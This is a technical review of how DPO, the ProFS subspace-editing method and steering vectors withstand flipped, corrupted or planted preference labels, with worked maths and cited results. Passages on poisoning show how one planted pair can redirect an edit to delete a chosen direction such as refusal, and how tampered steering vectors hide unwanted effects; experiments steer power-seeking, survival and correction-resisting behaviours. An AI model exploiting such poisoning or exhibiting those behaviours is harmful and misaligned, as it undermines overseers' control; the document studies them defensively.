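Training on randomly flipped labels until the weights have changed a great deal doesn't always bias their direction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) simulated a linear version of DPO and minimized its loss completely. With normally distributed features, random flips don't change the expected direction. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, the fitted direction was about 22 degrees from the true one, compared with 9 degrees with correct labels. None of the noise-resistant methods tested did noticeably better, because the extra error came from having less usable data. Long and Servedio's counterexample therefore needs an unusual arrangement of features.

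The direction did change when flips depended on an irrelevant feature and the features had a skewed distribution. With 40% of labels flipped, the error reached 58 degrees.

Luo and colleagues also trained a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with added random flips. They measured how often it ranked unaltered test pairs correctly. They also had a reward model compare its answers with those of a model trained for two epochs without added flips. A win rate of 50% means the two models' answers were equally good by this measure.

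| Added flips | Win rate, 1 epoch | Win rate, 2 epochs | Ranking accuracy, 1 epoch | Ranking accuracy, 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 33.6% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 41.7% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 34.5% | 65.9% | 65.3% |

After one epoch, flipped labels had not reduced ranking accuracy, but they had made the answers clearly worse. A likely explanation is that ranking depends mainly on the direction in which training moves the model, while answer quality also depends on how far it moves. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) supports this, finding that models trained with 10% or 30% of labels flipped moved away from their starting point more slowly. More training can make up some of the distance. With 20% of labels flipped, two epochs gave a higher win rate than one epoch on unaltered labels.

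The second epoch may also have begun to harm the direction. It raised ranking accuracy by 2 points on unaltered labels but lowered it by 0.9 points with 20% of labels flipped and by 0.6 points with 30% flipped.

*ROPO* (2024) found clearer damage in models trained to summarize Reddit posts. With 20% or 40% of labels flipped, DPO generally did worse after two or three epochs than after one. The gap between the losses on flipped and correct pairs also shrank during training, as it would if the model were memorizing the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues saw win rates improve in the second epoch, perhaps because they trained only small added matrices, which gives the model less capacity to memorize.

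*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that DPO, run for five epochs on HH-RLHF, rarely changed which response Pythia-2.8B gave the higher probability before overfitting set in. Memorization could still begin early, before any ranking changes, because a margin measures change from the starting model. Training can give a flipped pair a large positive margin while the model still gives the labelled loser the higher probability.

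Recent work on other networks shows that the order of learning depends on the task. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) studied small classifiers trained on partly corrupted labels. With 20% of labels corrupted, the network still predicted the correct class for 96% of the corrupted examples after five epochs. Across corruption rates, test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorization began around epochs 10 to 12. By epoch 200 the networks had memorized at least 96% of the wrong labels, and stopping early would have avoided nearly all of this memorization.

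In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), by contrast, networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones from the start. The paper attributes this to the stronger training signal that each wrong label can produce. Arithmetic probably offers no simple pattern for a network to learn in its first few steps, so early stopping would not help there. Preference training is likely to resemble the classifiers when the starting model already separates good responses from bad ones, and less so when it doesn't.

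### Whether DPO only shifts activations in one direction

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO does little more than add multiples of one vector to a model's activations. If that were all DPO could do, it would resemble the five pairs that share one direction. Random flips would shorten the shift, and the model could not memorize individual pairs.

Their derivation starts from the model's last hidden state h. If each response is a single token and the output layer is fixed, the difference between the responses' log-probabilities is h·(e⁺ − e⁻), where e⁺ and e⁻ are the output vectors of the two tokens. The gradient therefore pushes h along e⁺ − e⁻. But e⁺ − e⁻ depends on the tokens, and real responses contain many, so the derivation gives a single direction only if the token differences happen to point the same way.

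The measurements are stronger evidence. Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured how far the hidden state moved for each held-out prompt. The cosine similarity between each shift and the average shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96, and the second singular value of the shifts was usually less than a tenth of the first. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations nearly restored its original behaviour, so this shift affects what the model does.

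The shifts can lie nearly along one direction and still leave room for memorization. A cosine of 0.94 with the main direction leaves about 12% of a shift's squared length outside it. If the shifts have similar lengths and no other direction has more than a hundredth of the main direction's squared length, that 12% must spread over at least a dozen directions. Those directions could contain prompt-specific learning, including memorized flips.

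A constant shift also can't explain Im and Li's Llama results. Their two groups of prompts needed opposite answers, and with a fixed output layer, adding the same vector to both would push both towards the same answer. Raina and colleagues also used β = 1, ten times Im and Li's value. A higher β keeps a model closer to its starting point, which may make the change look simpler.

They did not test flipped labels. If DPO only shifts activations in one direction, the gap between the losses on randomly flipped pairs and correct pairs should widen during training, as it does in the five-pair example. *ROPO* found that the gap narrowed, which suggests that DPO does more than that, at least over several epochs.

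## Removing a toxic subspace when half the labels are wrong

If random flips reverse half the labels, a mean difference shrinks to nearly zero and DPO's first step has no useful direction, but a principal direction can remain detectable. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), a method based on principal directions, on data with up to half the labels flipped. ProFS looks for the directions in a model's representations that are associated with toxic language and removes them from the weights.

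### How ProFS edits a model

Each pair in the main experiment contains a text based on Wikipedia and a toxic variant that a language model generated. ProFS runs both texts through the model and records their representations at every layer from about the middle upwards. It then does the following at each of those layers:

1. Stack the pairs' difference vectors as the rows of a matrix.
2. Average the representations of the texts labelled non-toxic, and remove each row's component along that average.
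3. Find the top k principal directions of the rows, v₁ to vₖ, by singular value decomposition.
4. Replace a weight matrix W with (I − P)W, where I is the identity matrix and P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ.

W is the output matrix of the layer's feed-forward block, where earlier research found that models encode many concepts. After the edit, the block's output no longer has any component along the deleted directions. For example, if the only deleted direction is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

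To interpret a direction, the researchers looked up the words that it makes the model most likely to write. In GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from OpenAI, the top two directions corresponded mostly to swear words and insults, while the next two corresponded to general topics such as politics. They therefore deleted two directions per layer in GPT-2 and ten in larger models. The average from step 2 corresponded to commas and words like "and" and "the". When they skipped step 2, the edit damaged the model's ability to use these words, and it wrote gibberish.

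### Why flips leave the directions unchanged

The principal directions depend on the difference vectors only through the sum of their outer products, d₁d₁ᵀ + … + dₙdₙᵀ. Flipping a label changes the sign of its difference vector d, which leaves ddᵀ the same. For example, (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both give the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Flipped labels therefore don't change the principal directions, whether the flips are random or targeted, and at any flip rate.

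Wrong labels do affect step 2, because the average is taken over the texts labelled non-toxic. If a is the true non-toxic average and b the toxic one, flipping a random share ε of the labels changes the expected average from a to (1 − ε)a + εb. The proof of invariance doesn't account for this, but the effect is small in GPT-2 medium, where a and b point in almost the same direction at every layer. If they were equally long and 5 degrees apart, flipping half the labels would turn the average by only 2.5 degrees. The effect could be larger in data where the two sides differ in subject or format.

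### The comparison with DPO

Uppaal and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and the classifier Detoxify scored the continuations. The unedited model's toxicity score was 48.0%. The table shows the results with 500 pairs, averaged over three runs. Its last column applies the factor (1 − 2ε)² to estimate how many clean pairs would give an average of the same quality.

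| Labels flipped | Toxicity, ProFS | Toxicity, DPO | Equivalent clean pairs for an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8% | 37.6% | 500 |
| 10% | 26.5% | 42.1% | 320 |
| 20% | 26.7% | 44.6% | 180 |
| 30% | 26.8% | 45.8% | 80 |
| 40% | 27.3% | 48.0% | 20 |
| 50% | 28.2% | 51.4% | 0 |

ProFS lost at most 1.3 points. The standard deviations at the two ends were 0.9 and 1.5 points, so the loss could be due to chance or to wrong labels affecting the average.

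At flip rates up to 40%, DPO got worse by about as much as it would from losing usable data. On clean labels, it reached 46.1% toxicity with 100 pairs, 47.4% with 50 and 47.5% with 20, close to its results at flip rates of 30% and 40%. Losing data doesn't explain the last row, where DPO made the model more toxic than it was before training. Labels that carry no information should have left toxicity near 48%, and the reason for the extra 3.4 points is unclear.

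ProFS also did better on clean labels, and with less data. It reduced toxicity to 30.6% with only 50 pairs, whereas DPO reached 36.4% with 2,000. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds on one graphics processor and DPO took 187. But ProFS did more damage to the model's general ability, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO raised it only to 29.8.

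The researchers also edited Mistral 7B with 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4's answers replace the preferred responses. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answers to the original model's in 78.2% of comparisons, while DPO achieved 74.1%. The researchers don't report flipping any labels in this test, so it shows that ProFS can handle broader preferences but not that it stays robust to wrong labels when it does. HH-Golden is also unusually well suited to a method that relies on a principal direction, because the preferred answers all come from one strong model and probably differ from the rejected ones in a consistent way.

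The judge's standards also seem doubtful. In response to a question about how to build a phishing site, the original Mistral model replied that it was impossible and explained web encryption. The judge preferred the edited model's answer, even though that answer included the line "you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed".

### Deleting a trait without knowing which side is better

ProFS withstands flipped labels because it never uses the information they corrupt. Uppaal and colleagues note that flipping every label gives the same result as flipping none, so someone who reversed all the labels to make a model more toxic would still get a less toxic one.

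Other methods in the study do depend on which side is treated as toxic. DExperts, which compares a toxic and a non-toxic model while generating text, cut toxicity to 13.9%. Swapping the two models raised toxicity to 88%.

Deletion works for toxicity, probably because toxicity is one-sided. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that pushing a model along a toxic direction made swear words likely, while pushing it the opposite way gave unrelated fragments such as "BorderStyle". Little is lost if the model can't move either way. Many preferences aren't like this. If people prefer concise answers, deleting the direction that separates long answers from short ones won't make the model concise, and at best will stop it from varying the length of its answers.

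The information missing from the labels must come from elsewhere. ProFS assumes that the largest consistent difference within the pairs is the unwanted trait, and its developers checked this against measured toxicity. They chose the number of directions by cross-validation and tested different ranges of layers. Editing layers 1 to 10 of GPT-2 instead of 15 to 24 raised toxicity to 74.6%. In a later article about the method, *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) say they keep only directions whose top words are toxic. Reading a few word lists is much less work than checking 500 labels, but it only helps if the trait shows up in individual words.

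The choice of baseline also makes ProFS look better. The researchers compared it with plain DPO, which Xu and colleagues found to be one of the two methods most sensitive to flipped labels in their tests. Three modified versions of DPO held up moderately well. None could recover a preference from labels that are wrong half the time, but they might have narrowed the gap with ProFS when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

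### Is ProFS a denoised DPO step?

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a "denoised" version of a single DPO step. They model each representation as the sum of a common-word part, a toxic part (in the toxic text only), a context part that both texts share, and random noise. The first DPO step averages terms that contain all four parts, so it needs many pairs before the noise cancels. ProFS removes the context by subtraction and the common words in step 2, then uses singular value decomposition to find the toxic part.

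As evidence, they computed DPO's first gradient G from 8, 32 and 128 pairs and measured how much of it lies in the toxic subspace with the ratio ‖PG‖/‖G‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio was well above that of a random matrix, and it was higher with more pairs and in later layers.

This supports some overlap between the gradient and the subspace, but a ratio can be well above chance and still be small. For a two-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions, the chance level is about √(2/1024) ≈ 0.04. A ratio of 0.3 would be about seven times that, yet 91% of the gradient's squared length would still lie outside the subspace.

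The simplified model also doesn't match the edit very well. In the model, the toxic part appears in the input to the weight matrix, which suggests changing W to W(I − P). ProFS uses (I − P)W, which applies the projection to the output. A simpler explanation for the measured overlap may be that DPO lowers the probability of swear words and the deleted directions produce them.

The methods differ most clearly when every label is reversed, which reverses DPO's first step but leaves the ProFS edit unchanged. They may find the same axis, but only DPO uses the labels to determine which way to move along it. ProFS removes noise from variation between texts, but this is not what makes it immune to wrong labels.

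Research on how DPO works is compatible with a shared axis. *Alignment is Localized* patched activations from a preference-tuned model into another model and found that a few principal components accounted for nearly all of the effect, so preference tuning can be low-dimensional. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested whether DPO works by dampening a few toxic neurons, and found that these accounted for only 2.5 to 24% of the drop in toxicity. This is still compatible with a toxic subspace, since thousands of other neurons can each write a little along the same direction. Duan and colleagues removed the 500 most toxic vectors from GPT-2 medium and lowered its toxicity by only 8 points.

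### Larger models

The flip experiment used only GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Duan and colleagues have since compared ProFS and DPO on newer models. They used clean labels, with 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO. The table gives toxicity on the same kind of prompts.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
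| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 39.2% | 31.7% | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | 27.5% | 29.6% | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.9% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.4% | 29.1% | 23.1% | 15.2 | 18.8 |

On a second set of prompts, ProFS was clearly better on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and DPO was slightly better on the other two models. So ProFS usually removes more toxicity, but it does more harm to the model's ordinary writing. The invariance to label flips follows from the algebra and should hold for any model, though the size of the leak through the average might differ between models.

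Duan and colleagues also found that the top direction isn't always toxic, even when every label is right. In a small Qwen3 model, the top directions at some layers gave swear words, while those at the last layer gave words like "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Their method, GLOSS, collects candidate directions from all layers and keeps those whose top words often appear on a list of bad words, which serves as a small set of trusted labels. Without this filter, toxicity on Qwen3-8B rose from 25.3% to 29.8%.

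Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, describe ProFS but didn't test it, because it mainly targets toxic content and they were studying safety more broadly. They warn that edits of this kind depend heavily on good example pairs. ProFS can depend on good pairs and still be immune to flipped labels, because a pair whose texts don't differ in toxicity is useless however it is labelled.

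### Giving the direction a sign

Strengthening a trait requires deciding which end of the principal direction is the good one. *EasySteer* (2025), which presents software for steering language models, compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples and reverses the direction if the positive average is lower. The gap between those averages is v·μ, where μ is the mean difference, so the labels matter again, but only for deciding whether to reverse the direction. If there are enough pairs, random flips at a rate below 50% rarely change that decision. An adversary could still change it with the same 17 flips that reversed the mean in the earlier 100-pair example.

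A few trusted labels would be a safer way to choose the sign. If the axis is correct and each trusted label has a 25% chance of being wrong, a majority vote over 25 of them picks the right sign with a probability of about 99.7%. This is an advantage of principal directions, because a large dataset can supply the axis even when its labels are worthless.

Standard principal component analysis (PCA) spoils this because it first subtracts the average from the data. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, while PCA finds the direction in which the difference vectors vary most, which may be quite different.

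Wrong labels can help PCA find the toxic direction when the average difference is subtracted first. If the difference vectors are all (2, 0) plus a little noise, subtracting their average leaves only the noise. If half the labels are wrong at random, the vectors are a mixture of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their average is near zero and PCA finds the horizontal direction. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes a steering method called LAT that takes differences between randomly paired activations, which should have much the same effect. ProFS avoids losing the toxic direction because it removes the average representation of the non-toxic texts, not the average difference.

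### Principal directions as reward models

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to the difference vectors of 550,000 preference pairs and used each principal direction as a separate reward model. With representations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, the top direction scored 86.9% on RewardBench, a standard test, against 86.2% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. For a new user, they weighted the directions by how well each fits a small set of that user's labelled choices.

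The result is less surprising than it looks, because the representations came from models that had already learned from labelled preferences how to score responses. The largest differences between their representations of good and bad answers could well reflect those scores.

The mathematical argument for the method is also flawed. It approximates the per-example weight as 1/2 + cm for a small margin m, and assumes that the mean difference is zero so that the 1/2 drops out. The best weights w then satisfy Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the average outer product and λ > 0 is the strength of a penalty on large weights. This would make w a principal direction if c were positive, but c is −1/4 and Σ can't have a negative eigenvalue, so the only solution is w = 0. This is expected because the labels affect a linear logistic model only through the mean difference, which the argument assumes is zero.

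In ordinary preference data, the preferred direction may be far from the top principal direction. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that a mean difference predicted 59% of choices in the PRISM dataset and 64% in the Community Alignment dataset, about as well as a trained reward model. If the projections are roughly normal, these accuracies imply that the mean accounts for only about 5% and 11%, respectively, of the average squared projection along its own direction, and the rest is variation from pair to pair. The top principal direction could easily be topic or length, and in that case deleting it would do nothing useful.

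### What a planted pair can do

Poisoned pairs are a more serious threat to ProFS than flipped labels, because each difference vector contributes in proportion to its squared length. Suppose 20 honest pairs all have the difference vector (2, 0). They add 20 × 2² = 80 to the matrix of outer products along the first axis. One planted pair with the vector (0, 10) adds 10² = 100 along the second axis, so the top principal direction turns by 90 degrees and the edit deletes the direction the attacker chose.

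The mean difference does much better against this attack. The 21 vectors add up to (40, 10), which is only 14 degrees from the honest direction.

Deleting two directions instead of one would also remove the toxic direction, but the model would still lose the attacker's direction, which it might need to refuse dangerous requests. A second planted pair along a third axis would push the toxic direction out of the top two.

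It isn't clear how easily an attacker could write a pair of texts whose representations differ five times as much as those of an ordinary pair. If two representations have length L and cosine similarity c, their difference has length L√(2(1 − c)). An ordinary pair with a similarity of 0.98 therefore has a difference of length 0.2L. The planted pair would need a difference of length L, which requires a similarity of 0.5. Similarity that low may be hard to achieve in a model where all representations share a large common component.

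The cap on vector length that protects a mean works here too. If no vector may be longer than 2, each planted pair adds at most 4, and the attacker needs more than 20 of them to outweigh the honest pairs. Flipped labels still have no effect under the cap, since d and −d are equally long.

The cap wouldn't stop an attacker who changes every pair slightly. Shifting each of 4,096 coordinates by a small amount δ moves a vector by 64δ, which can be much larger than the honest signal. In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) study this case for principal directions in general. They prove that an efficient algorithm can still find nearly the best directions if the honest data lies close to a subspace whose directions are each concentrated on relatively few coordinates.

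## Steering vectors computed from corrupted pairs

ProFS deletes directions from a model's weights, whereas steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it generates text. This vector is usually a mean difference, so steering experiments show how well an average withstands corrupted pairs in a real language model.

To compute a steering vector, an engineer collects pairs of answers to the same prompts, one with the desired behaviour and one without. For example, one collection listed on the page *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* has 994 pairs that differ in length and style but not in meaning. The engineer runs the model on both answers in each pair and records the activations at one layer. Averaging the activations for each side and subtracting one average from the other gives the mean difference, v.

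To apply the steering vector v, the engineer adds αv to the activations at that layer, usually for every token the model generates. The number α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. If the activation is (1, 2), the vector is (2, 0) and α is 0.5, the steered activation is (2, 2).

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* gives a reason to prefer the mean difference. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two answers in a pair, the paper proves that the mean difference is the vector v that minimizes the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². The mean difference was also more accurate than a principal direction or the weights of a trained classifier on all seven behaviours tested with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. But the proof applies to whatever pairs are in the dataset, so if a fifth of them are bad, the mean difference is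 the best fit to the good and bad pairs together.

### Three ways of damaging the data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted steering data and measured the effect. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). They tested six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets: coordinating with other AIs, favouring short-term rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector from 800 pairs and tested it on 200 others.

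Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The score was the model's logit (the raw number it converts into a probability) for that answer minus its logit for the other, so a higher score means a stronger preference for the answer that shows the behaviour. The researchers averaged the scores from three runs, each with a different random choice of pairs to corrupt.

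They corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in one of three ways:

- They replaced pairs with strings of random characters of similar length.
- They flipped labels at random.
- They replaced pairs with pairs for one of the other five behaviours.

Steering mostly still worked when 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted, regardless of the type of corruption. At higher rates, the results depended on whether the corruption shortened the steering vector or changed its direction.

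### Corruption that shortens the vector

Random text did little harm to steering. It shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. This is expected because if both answers in a pair are random text, their difference averages to zero, so replacing a share ρ of the pairs leaves (1 − ρ)μ, where μ is the clean mean difference.

Label flips shorten the vector twice as fast as random text does, to (1 − 2ε)μ. At 30% corruption, random text leaves 70% of the length and flips leave 40%. The measurements fit this pattern, with flips shortening the vector much more than random text did. Flips changed the direction even less than random text, but steering became clearly weaker once they exceeded about 20%.

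Part of that weakness comes from the experiment's design. The researchers chose α once for each model and behaviour, using the clean vector, and kept it fixed for the corrupted ones. A vector that pointed the right way but had lost half its length therefore scored poorly. Anderson and colleagues conclude from the angles that steering would be almost immune to flips if the engineer could retune α.

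Without knowing the flip rate, the engineer could raise α until the behaviour is strong enough on a few reliable test questions. Raising α doesn't help against targeted flips that change the vector's direction.

### Corruption that turns the vector

Pairs for another behaviour do turn the vector. If μ_A is the mean difference for the intended behaviour and μ_B the one for the injected behaviour, replacing a share ρ of the pairs gives an expected vector of

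(1 − ρ)μ_A + ρμ_B.

The effect depends on how similar the two behaviours are, which Anderson and colleagues measure by the cosine between the behaviours' clean vectors. In Llama, coordinating with other AIs had a cosine of −0.67 with resisting correction and 0.80 with seeking power. The table shows the formula's results for these values and for unrelated behaviours, assuming that 30% of pairs are replaced and both clean vectors have length 1. A "push" is the length of the steering vector along a behaviour's direction.

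| Cosine | Push towards intended behaviour (clean: 1.00) | Push towards other behaviour, clean | Push towards other behaviour, corrupted | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | 0.50 | −0.67 | −0.17 | 24° |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 23° |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 11° |

When the intended and injected behaviours are opposed, the clean vector suppresses the injected behaviour, and the corrupted vector mostly loses this effect. In the Llama experiments, the intended behaviour became weaker and the injected one stronger. The larger models usually gave similar results, but in a few cases the injected pairs weakened the intended behaviour without strengthening the injected one.

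When the behaviours are similar, the damage is smaller but harder to notice, because an engineer who tested only the intended behaviour would see nothing wrong. The intended behaviour loses only 6% in the calculation, and in several experiments it became stronger, but the injected behaviour still increased.

A general ability test wouldn't reveal the problem either. Corrupted vectors hardly changed the models' scores on TinyMMLU, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that deliberate tampering can add an unwanted effect while the vector's length and declared effect stay almost the same. It therefore makes sense to test a steered model for unintended changes in behaviour, especially dangerous ones.

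A steering vector can also point in the wrong direction when every label is correct. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A steering method that uses averages scored 0.306 on this data, compared with 0.565 on a balanced set of the same size, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583. Preference pairs are probably less vulnerable, because both responses answer the same prompt and subtracting one from the other removes much of the shared topic.

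### Robust mean estimation

If corrupted pairs have changed a steering vector's direction, retuning α can't correct it, but a better average might. A robust mean estimator is designed to estimate the mean of the clean data even when some points are corrupted. In the standard contamination model, a fraction 1 − η of the points comes from a clean distribution, and the adversary chooses the distribution of the rest. In a stronger version, the adversary sees the clean points and then replaces a fraction η of them.

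The median works well with a single coordinate, but with thousands, bad points are harder to detect because honest points are also far from their mean. If each of d coordinates varies with a standard deviation of 1, a typical honest point is about √d from the mean, or 64 for d = 4,096. An adversary can put all the bad points together at that same distance, where none of them looks unusual.

Suppose 10% of the points are bad and each is off by 1 in every coordinate. The ordinary mean is then off by 0.1 per coordinate, a total distance of 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. The median of each coordinate taken separately is off by more, about 0.14 per coordinate or 8.9 in total, because an error of 1 isn't extreme enough for the median to reduce its influence much.

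Practical methods had errors of this order, η√d, for decades, according to *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025). *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) describes the estimators available at the time as either too slow to compute or able to tolerate only a tiny fraction of errors in the data.

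Methods developed since about 2016 use the fact that bad points can move the mean far only if they lie in a similar direction. In the example, the cluster raises the variance along its direction from 1 to about 370. A filter can find the direction with the largest variance, remove the points farthest out along it, and repeat until no direction has suspiciously large variance. For normally distributed data, the best guarantees limit the error to a constant times η√(log(1/η)), which doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. At η = 0.1, this limit is 0.15 times the constant.

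These guarantees require on the order of d/η² data points, or about 400,000 for 4,096 dimensions and 10% corruption. This is far more than the 800 pairs that Anderson and colleagues had.

They also require assumptions about the honest points, typically that these follow a normal distribution with a known spread. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a cluster of points could come from an adversary or from honest people with different tastes, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone. This is awkward for preference data, where many disagreements are matters of taste.

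Anderson and Phillips tested estimates of the mean on 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% corruption. The ordinary mean had an error of 2.47, while two modern filters had errors of 13.5 and 20.8. With so few points, some directions have a large variance by chance, and the filters treated this as corruption. After the researchers raised the filters' threshold to allow for chance, the errors fell to 1.07 and 1.04, about what the mean of the uncorrupted points alone would give.

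The higher threshold also lets more corruption through. With 4,096 dimensions and 800 points, the corrected filter acts only when the variance in some direction is about 13 times the normal level.

### The Lee–Valiant estimator

The estimator that worked best on steering data is much simpler. Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, compute it from n points as follows:

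1. Take a share γ of the points and divide them into blocks. Average each block, then take the median of the block averages in each coordinate. This gives a rough centre, κ.
2. Find the t points farthest from κ and discard them.
3. Take the remaining points that step 1 didn't use, add up their differences from κ, divide the sum by n, and add the result to κ.

Suppose there are ten numbers. Step 1 uses five of them, whose average is 1, and gives κ = 1. The other five are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9. With t = 1, step 2 discards the 9. The remaining four differ from κ by −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.1, so the estimate is 1 + 0.1/10 = 1.01. The ordinary mean of all ten numbers is 1.81.

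Anderson and Phillips use half the points for step 1, divide them into ten blocks, and set t to the share of points they expect to be bad, which anyone using the method has to guess. They also tried a simpler version that just averages the points left for step 3, and it did slightly better.

Lee and Valiant's theorem assumes independent samples from a single distribution, in which rare but genuine extreme values can distort the ordinary mean. They did not design the method for data corrupted by an adversary. With γ = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem's formula also requires about 28 billion points, although they did not try to make the constants small. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the estimator to work on 800 partly corrupted pairs, and the case for using it rests on experiments.

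### How the estimators did on steering data

Anderson and colleagues applied each estimator separately to the activations with and without the behaviour, then subtracted one result from the other. On clean data, the Lee–Valiant vector worked about as well as the ordinary mean difference. With up to 30% random text, it was indistinguishable from a vector computed from the clean pairs alone.

It also improved steering in every test with flipped labels and nearly matched the clean result until the flip rate reached 40%. The improvement came mainly from restoring the steering vector's length, since the vector pointed in about the same direction as the ordinary mean. It likely works because flipping a label puts an answer on the wrong side of the comparison, where it tends to be farther from the centre than the correctly labelled answers.

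When the injected pairs were for an opposed behaviour, Lee–Valiant steering was again close to the clean result for both the intended and the injected behaviour.

Most of the other estimators, including a median of block averages and coordinate-wise pruning, gave almost the same results as the ordinary mean. Quantum entropy scoring, a filter that checks many directions at once for suspicious variance, often found no outliers at all. Yet it had been the most reliable method in Anderson and Phillips's tests on synthetic data, where the Lee–Valiant estimator was sometimes no better than the ordinary mean. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the filters failed because activations don't follow a normal distribution and have more dimensions than there are pairs. Good results on synthetic data evidently don't reliably predict which estimator will work on activations.

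The Lee–Valiant estimator sometimes failed when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. In one test, the researchers corrupted wealth-seeking data with power-seeking pairs, two behaviours with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The estimator discarded honest points and kept injected ones, so its vector was closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean difference was. This can happen if the injected points lie closer together than the honest ones, because the farthest points are then mostly honest. Even with similar behaviours, the estimator usually reduced the injected one.

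The researchers also applied the estimators to the difference vectors of the pairs. An ordinary mean gives the same result whether the differences are taken before or after averaging, but the robust estimators usually removed less of the corruption when applied to the differences.

With 8,068 training pairs instead of 800, the results varied less between runs, but the corruption did about as much harm, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still removed only part of that harm.

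### What one vector can't express

Even a perfect estimate of the mean difference shifts every prompt's activations in the same way, a limitation DPO doesn't share. Suppose people prefer short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for stories. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both and the length differences are similar, they cancel in the average, so the vector doesn't capture either length preference even though every label is right. DPO changes the weights, so it can teach the model to shorten one kind of answer and lengthen the other.

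How much this matters depends on the preference. *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) reports that a mean difference can beat DPO. Its method, PaLRS, computes a vector from 100 preference pairs about mathematics or programming and rescales it to the average activation's length before applying α. The rescaling would also undo the shortening that random flips cause, though La Cava and Tagarelli did not test flipped labels.

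They tried five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, steering raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.72 to 0.82. Across the five models, steered versions scored 2.6 to 20.5% higher on GSM8K than versions trained with DPO, and also scored higher on the programming test HumanEval. Preparing the vector took about a tenth as long as DPO.

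The comparison favours steering in several ways. DPO had only the same 100 pairs and made about 13 updates in each of three epochs, at a low learning rate. La Cava and Tagarelli also searched over data samples, token positions, layers and strengths for PaLRS and reported the best combination, but they list only one set of training settings for DPO. They used reduced versions of the benchmarks, on which such a search can easily select a combination that scored well by chance. The experiment shows that a mean difference is useful when data is scarce, but not that it would beat DPO trained on thousands of pairs.

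Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, computed vectors for a wider range of 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had other language models score the output. Steering worked well for traits that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone or bullet points. It worked poorly for rhyme, screenplay format and question-and-answer structure. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, and a vector that adds the same shift at every token can't easily produce that pattern.

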